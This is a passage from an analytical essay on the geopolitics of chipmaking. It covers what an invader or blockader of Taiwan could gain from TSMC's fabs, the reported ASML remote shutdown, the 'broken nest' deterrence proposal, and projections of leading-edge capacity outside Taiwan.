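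The dependence also didn't deter the Dutch from acting. The order's requirement that exports continue suggests that Karremans didn't think his action would provoke a ban. Such a deterrent can fail if a government doesn't recognise its own action as a seizure, or if it expects the other side to be more patient.

The power also weakens with use. The Chinese unit began looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025, found Chinese suppliers and started trial production in July and August 2026. It predicted that its three main product lines would need no foreign plant by the end of 2026. In November it claimed to have cut delivery times for some parts from 12–16 weeks to 4–6, although it was still moving existing products to the new wafers, according to ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026). Head office is adding packaging capacity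 in Malaysia and the Philippines and outsourcing some of the work. Each side is building the production stage it lacked, so the two are moving towards the first row of the table, where neither can stop the other.

The Chinese unit went from searching for wafers to trial production in less than a year, but these were some of the simplest chips on the market. Leading-edge fabs also depend on other countries for machines and materials, which are much harder to replace.

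## What an invader of Taiwan would gain from its fabs

American intelligence agencies do not think China plans to invade Taiwan in 2027, according to the annual threat assessment that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ODNI (2026), published in March. The office added that Chinese leaders have no fixed date for unification and would rather get the island without a war. Chinese officials know that a landing would be extremely difficult and carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened.

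The year 2027 is often cited because US officials believe Xi Jinping told his armed forces to be ready by then. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters story based on four unnamed people, reports that US officials now consider an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. One reason is Xi's anti-corruption campaign, which has reduced a military commission from seven members to two active ones, including Xi. Another is that Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 presidential election. The sources expect the danger to grow if the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth consecutive term.

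Some people think the March assessment is too relaxed. China experts called it faulty, according to The Washington Times (2026). Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) contrasted it with the Pentagon's statement, a few months earlier, that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027. General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific, still plans around 2027, according to UA.News' *US Army deploys forces amid possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan*. Shugart's *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (2026) points to years of expensive preparation, including equipment for landing forces without a port and civilian ferries modified to launch amphibious vehicles.

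Some of these views concern what China could do and others concern what it has decided to do, so they conflict less than they seem to. Xi may want the ferries ready without having decided to use them. Taiwan's government puts more weight on China's readiness. In November 2025 President Lai Ching-te asked for a special defence budget of about $40 billion and said Beijing aimed to be ready by 2027 to take the island by force.

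The Asia Society, an American institution, published an outlook on 1 December 2026. According to World Journal's *亞洲協會報告：2027年非北京設定武統台灣期限*, it includes a list by the retired US Army officer David Finkelstein of six possible reasons why China has not attacked Taiwan, and the island's chip factories are not among them. Five concern China's own politics and army, such as the political damage from losing and doubts about how well its troops would fight. The sixth is American intervention.

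### Stopping the chips without taking the fabs

China could also cut off Taiwan's chips without landing troops. In a blockade, its navy and air force would stop traffic to and from the island. In a quarantine, its coast guard would board or divert ships and call it customs enforcement. In *Defending Taiwan*, Freymann (2026) considers this kind of pressure both more likely and more dangerous than an invasion. Shipping companies would probably comply voluntarily, and little might seem to change on the first day. The United States would then have to choose between starting an economic crisis itself and letting Taiwan fall under China's control "with the chip fabs intact".

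The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, also sees this risk growing. It expects Xi to have stronger forces by 2028 but less confidence that political and economic pressure will persuade Taiwan, which could tempt him to try a quarantine or blockade, according to UDN's *九合一選舉前美國報告示警 兩岸關係進入關鍵24個月* (2026).

Such moves are hard to interpret, as the summer of 2026 showed. China sent dozens of coast guard ships to the waters east of Taiwan. Lyle Morris of the Asia Society, a former Pentagon official, saw this as a new way of asserting authority around the island, World Journal reports. In July, China sent patrol vessels there, probably as part of the same operation. The USCC thought they were meant to challenge Japan's maritime jurisdiction, according to Jiji Press' *China Diversifying Pressure on Japan over Taiwan* (2026). The two readings are compatible,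 but if specialists differ over a fleet's main target, governments are unlikely to agree within days on how to respond.

A quarantine at sea would not immediately stop chip exports, because finished chips are light and valuable and usually leave by air. But it could stop the fabs by cutting off fuel. Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy, and TSMC alone used roughly a tenth of the island's electricity in 2023 (Maremonti, *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains*, 2026). Nearly half of Taiwan's electricity comes from liquefied natural gas, which arrives by ship, and the law requires importers to hold only about eleven days' supply. The war with Iran has already cut shipments from Qatar (Global Taiwan Institute, 2026). The fabs could run for longer than eleven days, because coal stocks last longer and the government would probably cut off other users before TSMC. But China could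 still force Taipei to choose between powering homes and making chips, even if it never mentioned chips.

Estimates differ on how much notice other countries would get. US and Taiwanese military officials have warned that China could begin a blockade within "a matter of hours" and would need "minimal conversion time" before an attack, the Taipei Times (2025) reported from the USCC's previous annual report. Freymann, however, argues that China could not fully prepare an invasion in secret and that the crisis would build over weeks. Both can be right, because the ships that already drill around Taiwan can close a port quickly but cannot carry an army. Since China drills so often, though, the first week of a real mobilisation may look like another exercise. Freymann also expects that China might mobilise openly to apply pressure, keeping the option to attack or stand down.

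Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) cites a Bloomberg forecast that an air and sea blockade of Taiwan would reduce world output by 5%, and a war between the United States and China by nearly 10%. Most of the harm a blockade caused by cutting off chip supplies would come within months, and the invader would not own any of the fabs' machines.

### What a captured fab needs to run

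Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force". He said an invasion would leave the factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts, software and diagnosis. Chen Ming-tong, who headed Taiwan's National Security Bureau, made a similar argument to legislators that October. Both men wanted China to believe this. CFR's *Will China’s Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* agrees with them because the fabs need American and allied technology, which Washington would presumably withhold.

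None of them said how long a fab could keep running. TSMC does not publish the size of its stocks of chemicals and parts, so any answer has to come from accidents and trade disputes elsewhere in the industry. The times below are rough estimates, and each assumes that everything else is available.

| What the fab loses | How long production might last | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Seconds to hours | Samsung's Texas shutdown in 2021 |
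| Most of its engineers | Days | How fabs recover from earthquakes |
| ASML parts and service | Weeks to a few months | Wear in the light source; unnamed people quoted in the press |
| Japanese chemicals | One to three months | South Korean stocks in 2019 |
| Design software and new designs | A year or more | Masks for existing chips remain usable |

A fab stops when it runs out of any one essential supply, so a large stock of one does not make up for a shortage of another.

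**Power.** A fab needs uninterrupted electricity to keep its air clean and its processes stable. In February 2021, the local utility cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, because of a winter storm. Samsung had some warning and all its staff, and its suppliers were working normally, yet it needed about six weeks to return production to near normal. After a victory, an invader could restore fuel deliveries, which a besieged Taiwan could not. But it would also have to repair any war damage to power stations and lines, which Russia still has not managed to do at Zaporizhzhia.

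**Engineers.** Chipmaking has hundreds of steps and needs many willing specialists. After the large earthquake of April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its fab equipment working again within ten hours, which was possible because thousands of people knew what each machine should be doing and how to check it. An invader could hold engineers on the island, since there would be few ways out, and pay or threaten them. Some might cooperate. China's largest foundry, SMIC, already has a former TSMC research director, Liang Mong-song, as one of its two chief executives. But the invader would need many engineers to cooperate, and one who worked badly on purpose would be hard to catch.

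An EUV machine from ASML contains up to 700,000 components from about 800 suppliers, according to Maremonti. Its optics come from Carl Zeiss and its laser amplifiers from Trumpf, both in Germany. The laser hits about 50,000 droplets of tin every second. Technicians have to replace the mirror that collects the light because debris from the tin slowly dirties it.

An invader could strip some machines for parts to keep others running, but this would gain it little if all the machines were running short of the same part. Suppose it captures 100 machines whose mirrors have three months of use left on average. Engineers could run all 100 for three months or 25 for a year, but either way they would get 300 machine-months of work. Stripping helps more when different parts fail at different times, since a machine that is idle because it needs a mirror may still have a working laser.

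Japanese firms make nearly all the photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, used in EUV lithography. In July 2019 Japan tightened export controls on photoresist and two other materials bound for South Korea, and press reports put the Korean chipmakers' stocks at roughly one to three months. Japan began approving shipments in August, so nobody found out when the fabs would have stopped. A fab cannot simply switch to a lower-grade photoresist. In early 2019 one bad batch ruined so many wafers at a TSMC fab that it cut the company's quarterly revenue by about $550 million. Helium, which cools equipment, is another weak point because only a handful of countries produce it.

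Of the foreign supplies an invader could lose, chip designs and design software would matter least at first. To make more copies of a chip, a fab needs the masks that carry its pattern, and TSMC already has the masks for every chip it is making. An invader could therefore print more Nvidia processors without Nvidia's help, though it would soon lack the Korean memory to go with them. Designing new chips would be harder, because three firms, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, supply most of the software for advanced chips, and the United States can restrict all three. It did so for China in May 2025 but lifted the restriction after about five weeks, too soon to learn how well Chinese designers could manage without updates.

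China has chip designers who would want to use TSMC's production lines. Until 2024, TSMC made dies that ended up in Huawei's AI processors, apparently without knowing who the real customer was, so some Chinese designs already fit one of TSMC's older processes.

An invader could most plausibly run the older lines. TSMC's original 7-nanometre process does not use EUV, and Chinese engineers have long experience with the kind of lithography it needs. But SMIC can already make 7-nanometre chips in China, so the invader would have gone to war for more of something it already has. The newest fabs, which make the chips it lacks, would be the first to stop.

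### Can ASML switch the machines off?

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. The sources said that US officials had raised the subject privately with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, that the Netherlands had simulated an invasion to assess the risk, and that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could shut the machines down. They also said the machines need such frequent upkeep that they would quickly stop working without ASML's parts.

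ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment on the report. The claim that a remote switch exists therefore rests on anonymous sources. The dependence on outside parts and service is publicly documented, and Liu and Chen had spoken openly about it two years earlier, but neither claimed there was a switch. As far as is publicly known, neither ASML nor TSMC has since confirmed one or explained how it would work.

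Some kind of off switch is plausible, because makers of complicated machines routinely monitor them over a network and install software updates, and a company that can update a machine can usually stop it. But engineers can sometimes reverse a software shutdown. In August 2018 a virus disrupted several TSMC fabs for up to three days after employees installed a new tool without first scanning it, and TSMC's own engineers got everything running again. It isn't publicly known whether Chinese engineers with physical control of an EUV machine could remove a lock in a week, a year or not at all.

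An invader that expected a remote shutdown could also block the order by first cutting the undersea cables or the fabs' own connections. A trigger that stops the machines whenever they lose contact with ASML would solve this problem, but like an automatic trigger on Thomson and Forden's centrifuges, it could go off by accident, for example if a fishing boat broke a cable.

Whoever has the authority to shut down the fabs would have to use it early, probably before it was certain that Taiwan would lose. On the first day of a landing, a shutdown would take away nothing the invader already held, but waiting until troops reached the fabs might be too late. The choice would be even harder in a quarantine, because Taiwanese managers would still be running the fabs and shutting them down would look like helping China.

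If captured machines would stop within a few months anyway, a switch would mainly deny China those months of use. It would not prevent China from studying the hardware. Reuters reported in December 2025, again citing unnamed people, that China had built a prototype EUV machine that could produce the light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Dozens of intact ASML machines, even locked ones, would greatly help the project's engineers, and only physically destroying the machines would prevent that.

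### The broken nest

Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed this threat in "Broken Nest: Deterring China from Invading Taiwan", published in 2021 in the US Army War College's journal, *Parameters*. The title comes from a Chinese saying that no egg stays whole under an overturned nest. They thought China had become too strong for the United States to count on stopping an invasion by force, and that the United States should instead make the prize worthless. A critical article in The National Interest, *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, lists four elements of the plan: a robust defence of Taiwan, a resistance campaign prepared in advance, the self-destruction of TSMC, and a response from America's allies in the region.

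McKinney and Harris expected the destruction of TSMC to immobilise China's high-tech industries while the country fought a huge war. The economic costs would last for years after the war and might damage the Communist Party's legitimacy. If China held back, it would be reassured that giving up an invasion did not mean losing Taiwan for good. To make the threat credible to Beijing, they suggested an automatic mechanism triggered once an invasion was confirmed. They also wanted plans to evacuate the engineers.

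The main problem with threatening to wreck the fabs is credibility. Taiwan benefits if China believes the threat before a war, but once the war is lost, carrying it out would deter nothing and would ruin the people who still have to live there. A government that cares about its citizens would be tempted not to go through with it, and Beijing can foresee this. An automatic mechanism would remove the temptation, but a false alarm could then destroy the country's most valuable industry. It is hard to imagine Taiwan's voters agreeing to such a mechanism.

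The United States could make the threat instead, since the destruction would not be on its own soil. Robert O'Brien, Donald Trump's former national security adviser, said in 2023 that America and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands. When an American congressman mentioned blowing up TSMC a few weeks later, Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, replied that his forces would not tolerate it. An American plan to bomb Taiwan's main industry would also give Taiwan a reason to doubt how hard the United States would fight to defend it. The critics in The National Interest think the plan could harm Taiwan more than China. They also ask what would happen to the fabs TSMC owns in mainland China, which Taiwan could hardly blow up without attacking the mainland.

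Their other objection is that China wants Taiwan for reasons that have little to do with chips. The Taiwan Strait crises of 1954–55 and 1958 came decades before TSMC existed, and China's constitution calls unification a duty. Russia invaded Ukraine despite threats of heavy sanctions. CFR likewise argues that Beijing's aim predates the industry, and that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic damage. McKinney and Harris could reply that the threat of economic loss can deter China even if it wants Taiwan for other reasons. That is true in principle, but the loss has to be large compared with the gain, and nobody outside Beijing knows how Xi compares the two.

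The case for destroying the fabs is also weaker if Liu is right that nobody can run them by force. Let *V* be what working fabs would be worth to Beijing, and *p* the chance that it could get captured ones running. Destroying the fabs deprives Beijing of an expected value of *pV*. If Liu is right, *p* is close to zero and the threat removes almost nothing, because China would lose its supply of Taiwanese chips in either case. The threat is worth making if *p* is large, but then Liu's assurance is false. Advocates of destruction therefore cannot also rely heavily on the claim that the fabs would be useless to an invader, except to argue that even a small chance of success is too dangerous.

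### Working, idle or destroyed

The warning time depends on the condition in which an invader gets the fabs.

If the invader captured the fabs in working order, with staff and supplies, finished wafers would come out the next day. A wafer takes about three months to pass through a leading-edge fab, so the fab always contains about three months' output at various stages. The invader would wait less than with a new fab or an atomic plant that needs converting, but a trickle of processors would not be an important advantage.

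A simple model gives a rough estimate of how long the invader would need to match other countries' stock of AI chips. Suppose that the world's yearly output of these chips doubled each year until the seizure, and call the last year's output 1. All the chips made so far then add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and nearly all of them are in other countries' data centres. Taiwan makes about 90% of leading-edge chips, so if production stays at the old rate, the invader gains 0.9 a year and everyone else gains 0.1. After *t* years the invader has 0.9*t* and the others have 2 + 0.1*t*. The invader would have half as many chips as the others after about fourteen months, and an equal number after two and a half years.

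The model leaves out the invader's own fabs and existing chips, which would shorten the time, and its need for foreign memory, which would lengthen it. It also treats old and new chips as equivalent. A military project that needs only a few thousand processors might benefit within weeks. For a general advantage in AI, one to three years seems reasonable, but this assumes suppliers would keep serving the captured fabs, which they would probably do only if Taiwan had given in without much fighting.

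In the second case the fabs are intact but idle, so the time needed includes restarting them. Samsung's six weeks in Texas is close to the shortest possible time for a fab that has lost power for days, and Samsung had every advantage that an occupier would lack. The older lines might run again within a year. The newest ones would have to wait until foreign suppliers relented or China could make its own EUV parts, which would be around 2030 at best on the schedule Reuters reported. Including the time to build up a useful number of chips, the leading edge would take five years or more. This is a guess about Chinese engineering, which people have underestimated before.

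If the fabs are destroyed, the invader gets nothing from them and there is no warning time to measure. The invader would still have the surviving engineers, who might be worth more to it over ten years than the machines would have been.

| State of the fabs | What the invader gets | What others lose | Warning time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captured and working | Current chips at once; control over who receives them | Whatever the invader withholds | One to three years for a general advantage | Low; depends on suppliers |
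| Captured and idle | Machines to study; perhaps the older lines | Nearly all leading-edge supply | About a year or two for older chips, five or more for the newest | Low on the length; fairly high that it exceeds the first case |
| Destroyed | Surviving staff and documents | Nearly all leading-edge supply, for longer | None, because there is no output | High |

For the other countries, an idle fab and a destroyed one would have almost the same effect at first. But an idle fab can restart after a settlement, while a destroyed one takes years to rebuild. The invader could bargain with the prospect of a restart, as Russia has bargained with the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

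The outcome in the first row is closest to what the consultants of 1946 feared, and an amphibious invasion is the least likely way to bring it about. The fighting, the flight of engineers and the embargo that would follow all make it more likely that the fabs end up idle or destroyed. A quarantine that ends in a negotiated surrender could avoid all three. The invader's best chance of getting working fabs is therefore a quarantine, which is also the kind of attack that gives other governments the least reason to act together.

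### Soldiers in Hsinchu

After a landing, the only new thing other governments could learn from the capture of the fabs is whether China meant to use them. An occupier that wanted them running would guard the engineers, restore power to the science parks before the suburbs, and soon start asking foreign firms for photoresist and mirrors. An occupier that wanted only the island would have more urgent things to do. Much of this would be visible in satellite images and suppliers' order books.

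If Taipei gave in to a quarantine, the takeover of TSMC might be the first unmistakable event, though it might not be visible from outside at first. A new board could take office in Hsinchu and tell the fabs to fill Chinese orders first, and customers abroad would find out when their wafers did not arrive. Foreign suppliers could then stop shipments to the fabs within four days, as China did in the Nexperia dispute. But that would shut down the source of most of the world's AI processors, including those their own countries were still receiving, and the new management would probably offer to keep supplying those.

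## Fabs in the United States, Japan and Germany: what others would still hold

How long foreign suppliers could keep up a boycott of captured fabs depends on what the rest of the world can make without Taiwan, which at the end of 2026 is very little. TSMC has one leading-edge fab running outside Taiwan, near Phoenix, Arizona, and most of the chips made there still go to Taiwan for packaging. The company is building many more plants abroad, but forecasts of how much capacity will be outside Taiwan by 2030 differ by a factor of three.

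### What TSMC is building

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process after a length in nanometres (nm). The number no longer measures any part of the chip, but a smaller one means a newer process. TSMC's newest process, 2 nm, went into volume production at Hsinchu and Kaohsiung in Taiwan in the last quarter of 2025. The next full generation, A14, is due in 2028. TSMC's plants abroad get new processes later. Its chairman, C. C. Wei, said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company starts each new process in Taiwan because production has to work closely with research.

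| Site | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | Since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third fab | 2 nm | Before 2030; machines arrive from September 2027 |
| Arizona, fourth fab | 2 nm or newer | No date; site work had begun by July 2026 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | Older processes, mainly for image sensors | Since late 2024 |
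| Kumamoto, second fab | 3 nm | 2028 |
| Dresden, Germany | Older processes, for cars and industry | No date; under construction |
| Texas (proposed) | 2 nm or newer | 2031 |

Wei gave investors most of these dates. The details of Arizona's third and fourth fabs come from Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, and SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. Some press reports, including Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026), mistakenly say the second Arizona fab will use 2 nm. Wei said in April that it would use 3 nm.

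Dresden will therefore add no leading-edge capacity to what TSMC has outside Taiwan, and Kumamoto will add none until 2028. Until then, all of that capacity is in Arizona.

TSMC is expanding faster in Taiwan than abroad. It plans to open new 3 nm fabs in Tainan in the first halves of 2027 and 2028, and to more than double its 2 nm capacity in 2027. In October, according to Observer, Wei counted 13 wafer and packaging plants in development in Taiwan and five or six abroad. If the plants are all the same size, TSMC is adding at most 0.46 units of capacity abroad for every unit in Taiwan, and the balance ratio for its own plants can't rise above 0.46 while it keeps building in that proportion. The true limit is probably lower, because the overseas plants seem to include Dresden.

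### Twelve plants in Arizona

TSMC announced its Arizona site in 2020 as a $12 billion project. In July 2026 Wei added $100 billion, bringing the total to $265 billion, but reports gave different counts of the plants it would fund. TrendForce's *TSMC Boosts Arizona Investment by US$100B, Plans 4 More Fabs* (2026) cites a Bloomberg count of ten fabs and two packaging plants. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026) lists four new wafer fabs plus packaging plants.

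In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said there would probably be "four or more" additional fabs, and confirmed to an analyst that this figure combined wafer and packaging plants. The earlier plan had six wafer fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, which brings the total to at least 12 plants plus the research centre. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) also gives 12. An American official told Bloomberg that three of the four new plants might make wafers, which would mean nine wafer fabs and three packaging plants.

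Wei declined to give a firm schedule for the extra $100 billion and said the pace would depend on the market. TSMC's worldwide capital budget for 2026 is $60–64 billion. If Arizona received a third of that every year, spending $265 billion would take about 13 years. TSMC expects its budgets to grow, so the spending may go faster, but no one can work out from the $265 billion total what will be running in 2030. President Trump was due to speak on 4 December at the groundbreaking for the fifth phase, according to The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026).

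The sites beyond Arizona are less certain. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* describes an application for a campus in Brazos County that would open in 2031. The filing does not commit TSMC to buying the land. The Business Times' *TSMC mulls multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips*, a Bloomberg story citing unnamed sources, reports that the investment depends on Congress extending a 35% tax credit that expires at the end of 2026. The same sources said TSMC had also talked to officials in Singapore. TSMC has discussed using part of Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip project in Texas, but Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any such fab, and Musk wants to run Terafab himself.

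Three other companies make leading-edge chips outside Taiwan or intend to. Samsung makes them in South Korea and is building a fab in Taylor, Texas. Intel put its most advanced process, 18A, into mass production in Arizona in 2025 and also runs EUV machines in Ireland. Rapidus, a young company backed by the Japanese government, is trying to start 2 nm production in Hokkaido. Samsung and Intel already have far more capacity than Rapidus, but neither has won much AI accelerator business.

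### Why the projections differ

On 26 January 2026 Taiwan's deputy economy minister, Ho Chin-tsang, defended TSMC's US expansion to legislators who feared losing the industry. His ministry projected that Taiwan and the United States would split capacity below 5 nm 85 to 15 in 2030 and 80 to 20 in 2036 (Chuang and Wang, *Taiwan defends TSMC's US expansion as brain drain fears mount*, 2026). A month earlier the research firm TrendForce had projected that Taiwan would have only about 55% of the world's advanced capacity in 2030 and the United States about 28% (SemiMedia, *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%*, 2025).

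| Projection | Taiwan | Others | Balance ratio | Extra output needed to replace Taiwan's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy ministry, 2030 | 85% | 15% (United States only) | 0.18 | 5.7 times their own |
| Economy ministry, 2036 | 80% | 20% (United States only) | 0.25 | 4 times |
| TrendForce, 2030, United States alone | 55% | 28% | 0.51 | 2 times |
| TrendForce, 2030, all other countries | 55% | 45% | 0.82 | 1.2 times |

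The last two rows differ because the ministry counts capacity in only two countries, while TrendForce counts the whole world. This can't explain the difference between 0.18 and 0.51, because both figures compare only Taiwan and the United States.

Much of that difference probably comes from which processes each of them counts. TrendForce has in the past called everything from 16 nm down "advanced". A wider definition includes older lines at Intel and Samsung, and it can change the figures a lot even within TSMC. In the second quarter of 2026, processes of 7 nm and newer brought in 77% of TSMC's wafer revenue, but 3 nm and 2 nm together brought in only 33%. Even "below 5 nm" is ambiguous, because TSMC's 4 nm process is a refined version of its 5 nm process and the company reports their revenue together. Someone who treats 4 nm as part of the 5 nm generation would currently count nothing at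 TSMC's Arizona site as below 5 nm.

They may also cover different owners. TrendForce's American figure presumably includes Intel, which mostly makes its own processors. In April 2025, when the Arizona plan stood at $165 billion, Wei said the site would eventually have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below. That gives a ratio of 0.43 if the rest stays in Taiwan.

The ministry's definition is more relevant to AI accelerators, because the newest ones need the newer processes. But the ministry had a reason to choose a definition that reassured legislators, and leaving out South Korea and Japan makes the ratio too low. A fair guess for 2030 is between 0.2 and 0.5.

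TrendForce's figure needs a further correction if China is the invader, because some of the 17% outside Taiwan and the United States is in China itself, and China would be very unlikely to share it. If, for example, seven of those 17 points are Chinese, the other countries would hold 38 points against the 55 that China had seized, a ratio of 0.69. Adding China's own seven points to its side lowers the ratio to 0.61.

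Both projections came out before TSMC's announcement in July. The extra plants could change the figures for 2036 but hardly those for 2030, because TSMC needed more than four years to get from announcing its first Arizona fab to volume production there. If the ministry assumed six Arizona wafer fabs and TSMC builds nine of the same size, the American part rises from 20 to 30. With Taiwan's part still at 80, the ratio would go from 0.25 to about 0.38. But Taiwan's part will change too, and if TSMC expands its planned capacity there by a quarter, the ratio is 0.30.

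### Chips that still have to go to Taiwan

These ratios count every fab as useful wherever it is, but for now most of Arizona's wafers are of little use without packaging in Taiwan. The Daily Upside's *TSMC Considers New Plant in Lone Star State* reports that TSMC ships the vast majority of its Arizona-made chips to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging and aims to have CoWoS capacity in Arizona by 2029. An invader would therefore find American-made processors in Taiwanese packaging plants, and Phoenix would be left with wafers it could not turn into AI accelerators.

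As with Nexperia, the scarcer stage limits output. Suppose that in 2028 other countries have 15% of the wafer capacity for AI chips but only 3% of the packaging capacity. They could finish 3 chips for every 100 the world made before the invasion. The balance ratio for finished chips would be 3/97, or 0.03, compared with 0.18 for wafers.

Intel may offer a way round this, since it has its own advanced packaging method and plants outside Taiwan that use it. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's competition. But engineers design an AI chip and its package together, so a customer that switched after an invasion would have to redo part of the design and test it again.

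Memory has a similar problem. Some of the newer South Korean memory stacks sit on a base die, a chip that controls the memory above it. TSMC makes base dies with its 3 nm process, and those dies can come only from Taiwan until the second Arizona fab opens in 2027.

### Staff, customers and older processes

An Arizona fab that lost contact with Taiwan could probably go on making its current chips, but improving them would be harder. Taiwan's government says the core research staff will stay on the island, and Ho told legislators that TSMC's yields, the share of chips on a wafer that work, are best in Taiwan. The research centre planned for Arizona might eventually take over some of this work. TSMC also wants the site to become an "independent" cluster, and the Texas application includes a mask-making shop, which suggests that the company wants its American plants to depend less on Taiwan.

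The fabs abroad will also be busy. TSMC's fabs have almost no spare capacity, whereas oil producers had some when Iran's output stopped in 1951. Wei said in July that the gap between demand and supply was "so big" that the company was rushing to add plants everywhere. TSMC is already converting older machines to 3 nm work and getting more wafers from existing lines. Companies often take such measures after losing a supplier, but TSMC has largely exhausted them in peacetime.

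Governments could still ration capacity by ordering the remaining fabs to stop making phone chips and make only AI accelerators. Accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Rationing will work less well each year, because TSMC then expected accelerator revenue to grow by between 55% and 60% a year until 2029 and total revenue by about 25%, which would bring accelerators to roughly 45% of the total. If revenue is a fair guide to the number of wafers, fabs with 15% of the capacity could have met much of the AI demand in 2025, but could meet only about a third of the demand in 2029.

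Customers would take longer to start using capacity at Samsung and Intel than at TSMC's fabs abroad. A chip that TSMC makes in Tainan can move fairly easily to a TSMC fab abroad with the same process, but it would have to be redesigned for another company's process. TSMC's Wei said it took about five years to go from choosing a technology to producing in volume, though he has an interest in telling customers how hard it is to leave. In an emergency they would surely move faster, but probably not within a year.

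Taiwan also limits how new the processes abroad can be. In late 2025 officials described the rule as "N-2", which requires overseas plants to stay two generations behind those in Taiwan. The earlier limit was one generation. How strictly the rule applies is unclear, because people can count the versions between full generations differently. The Arizona plant will start making 3 nm chips when Taiwan is making 2 nm chips, which looks like one generation behind.

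TSMC's schedule already imposes a longer delay than the rule may require. It began making 3 nm chips in Taiwan in late 2022 and will start in Arizona almost five years later. The Texas plant would open with 2 nm chips about six years after Taiwan began making them. The delay holds the others back less in AI than its length suggests, because AI accelerators do not always use the newest process. Nvidia's Blackwell processors use 4 nm, and Arizona already makes them.

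### What Washington asked for

In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, proposed a "50-50 split", with American plants making half of the chips used in the United States. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, who led the tariff talks, refused. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in October that the split was impossible because TSMC was building six wafer fabs in the United States and ten in Taiwan, with more planned (Taipei Times).

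Lutnick's split would have left the balance ratio below 1. North American customers account for a little over 75% of TSMC's wafer revenue. If American fabs made half of those customers' wafers and Taiwan made all the rest, the United States would make 37.5% of the total and the ratio would be 0.6. The actual ratio would be lower, since many chips that American firms order end up in phones and computers sold elsewhere.

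The two governments announced a trade deal in January 2026. Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States, and another $250 billion is meant to bring over other parts of the chip supply chain. In return, Washington lowered its tariff on most Taiwanese goods to 15%. Lutnick then said the goal was to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, and the next month Cheng called this impossible too. If 40% of the fabs moved, the ratio would be 0.67. In January, Taiwan's economy ministry had projected a ratio of 0.25 for 2036.

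Trump returned to the higher figure in July, saying that the United States could have "50 percent of the chip market by the time I leave office". His term ends in January 2029. By then TSMC should have two, and possibly three, Arizona fabs in volume production. According to *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (Tseng, Lin and Chao, 2026), Kung replied that TSMC had announced 16 fabs and packaging plants for Taiwan and that the United States would never have that many. Reporters also asked him whether the plants abroad would weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield", the idea that the world's dependence on its chips deters an attack.

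Neither government has much direct control over the outcome. The Department of Commerce called TSMC's extra $100 billion a result of the January deal, while Wei said it was to support demand from American customers. He has told investors that the company builds abroad where customers want it to and governments help enough. TSMC expects the overseas plants to reduce its gross margin, which was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. A company this profitable can afford that, but it has no reason to keep adding plants abroad just to bring the balance ratio to 1.

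### Insurance for one side

The 1946 plan called for similar plants in rival countries. TSMC's spread is one-sided by comparison, because its new leading-edge fabs are going to the United States and its ally Japan, and none to China. TSMC's most advanced plant on the mainland, at Nanjing, makes chips at 16 nm and older, and American export controls exist partly to keep China from catching up.

If TSMC builds a fab in Phoenix instead of Tainan, America and its partners hold the same total, but the fab is in a place China cannot invade. This protects America and its partners without giving China any reason to feel safer. A balance would require a leading-edge fab with EUV machines somewhere like Shanghai, and no government that controls the technology is offering one. Gromyko said the Soviet Union could not count on the goodwill of the Authority's majority, and Chinese leaders could reasonably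 say the same of the United States.

The foreign fabs would still be worth having as insurance. If the captured fabs stopped, as the newest ones probably would, even a small output abroad would leave the other countries ahead of the invader. But they would face a shortage. On the two projections for 2030, they would keep between 15% and 45% of the previous supply of wafers, and fewer finished AI chips if the Arizona packaging plants were late.

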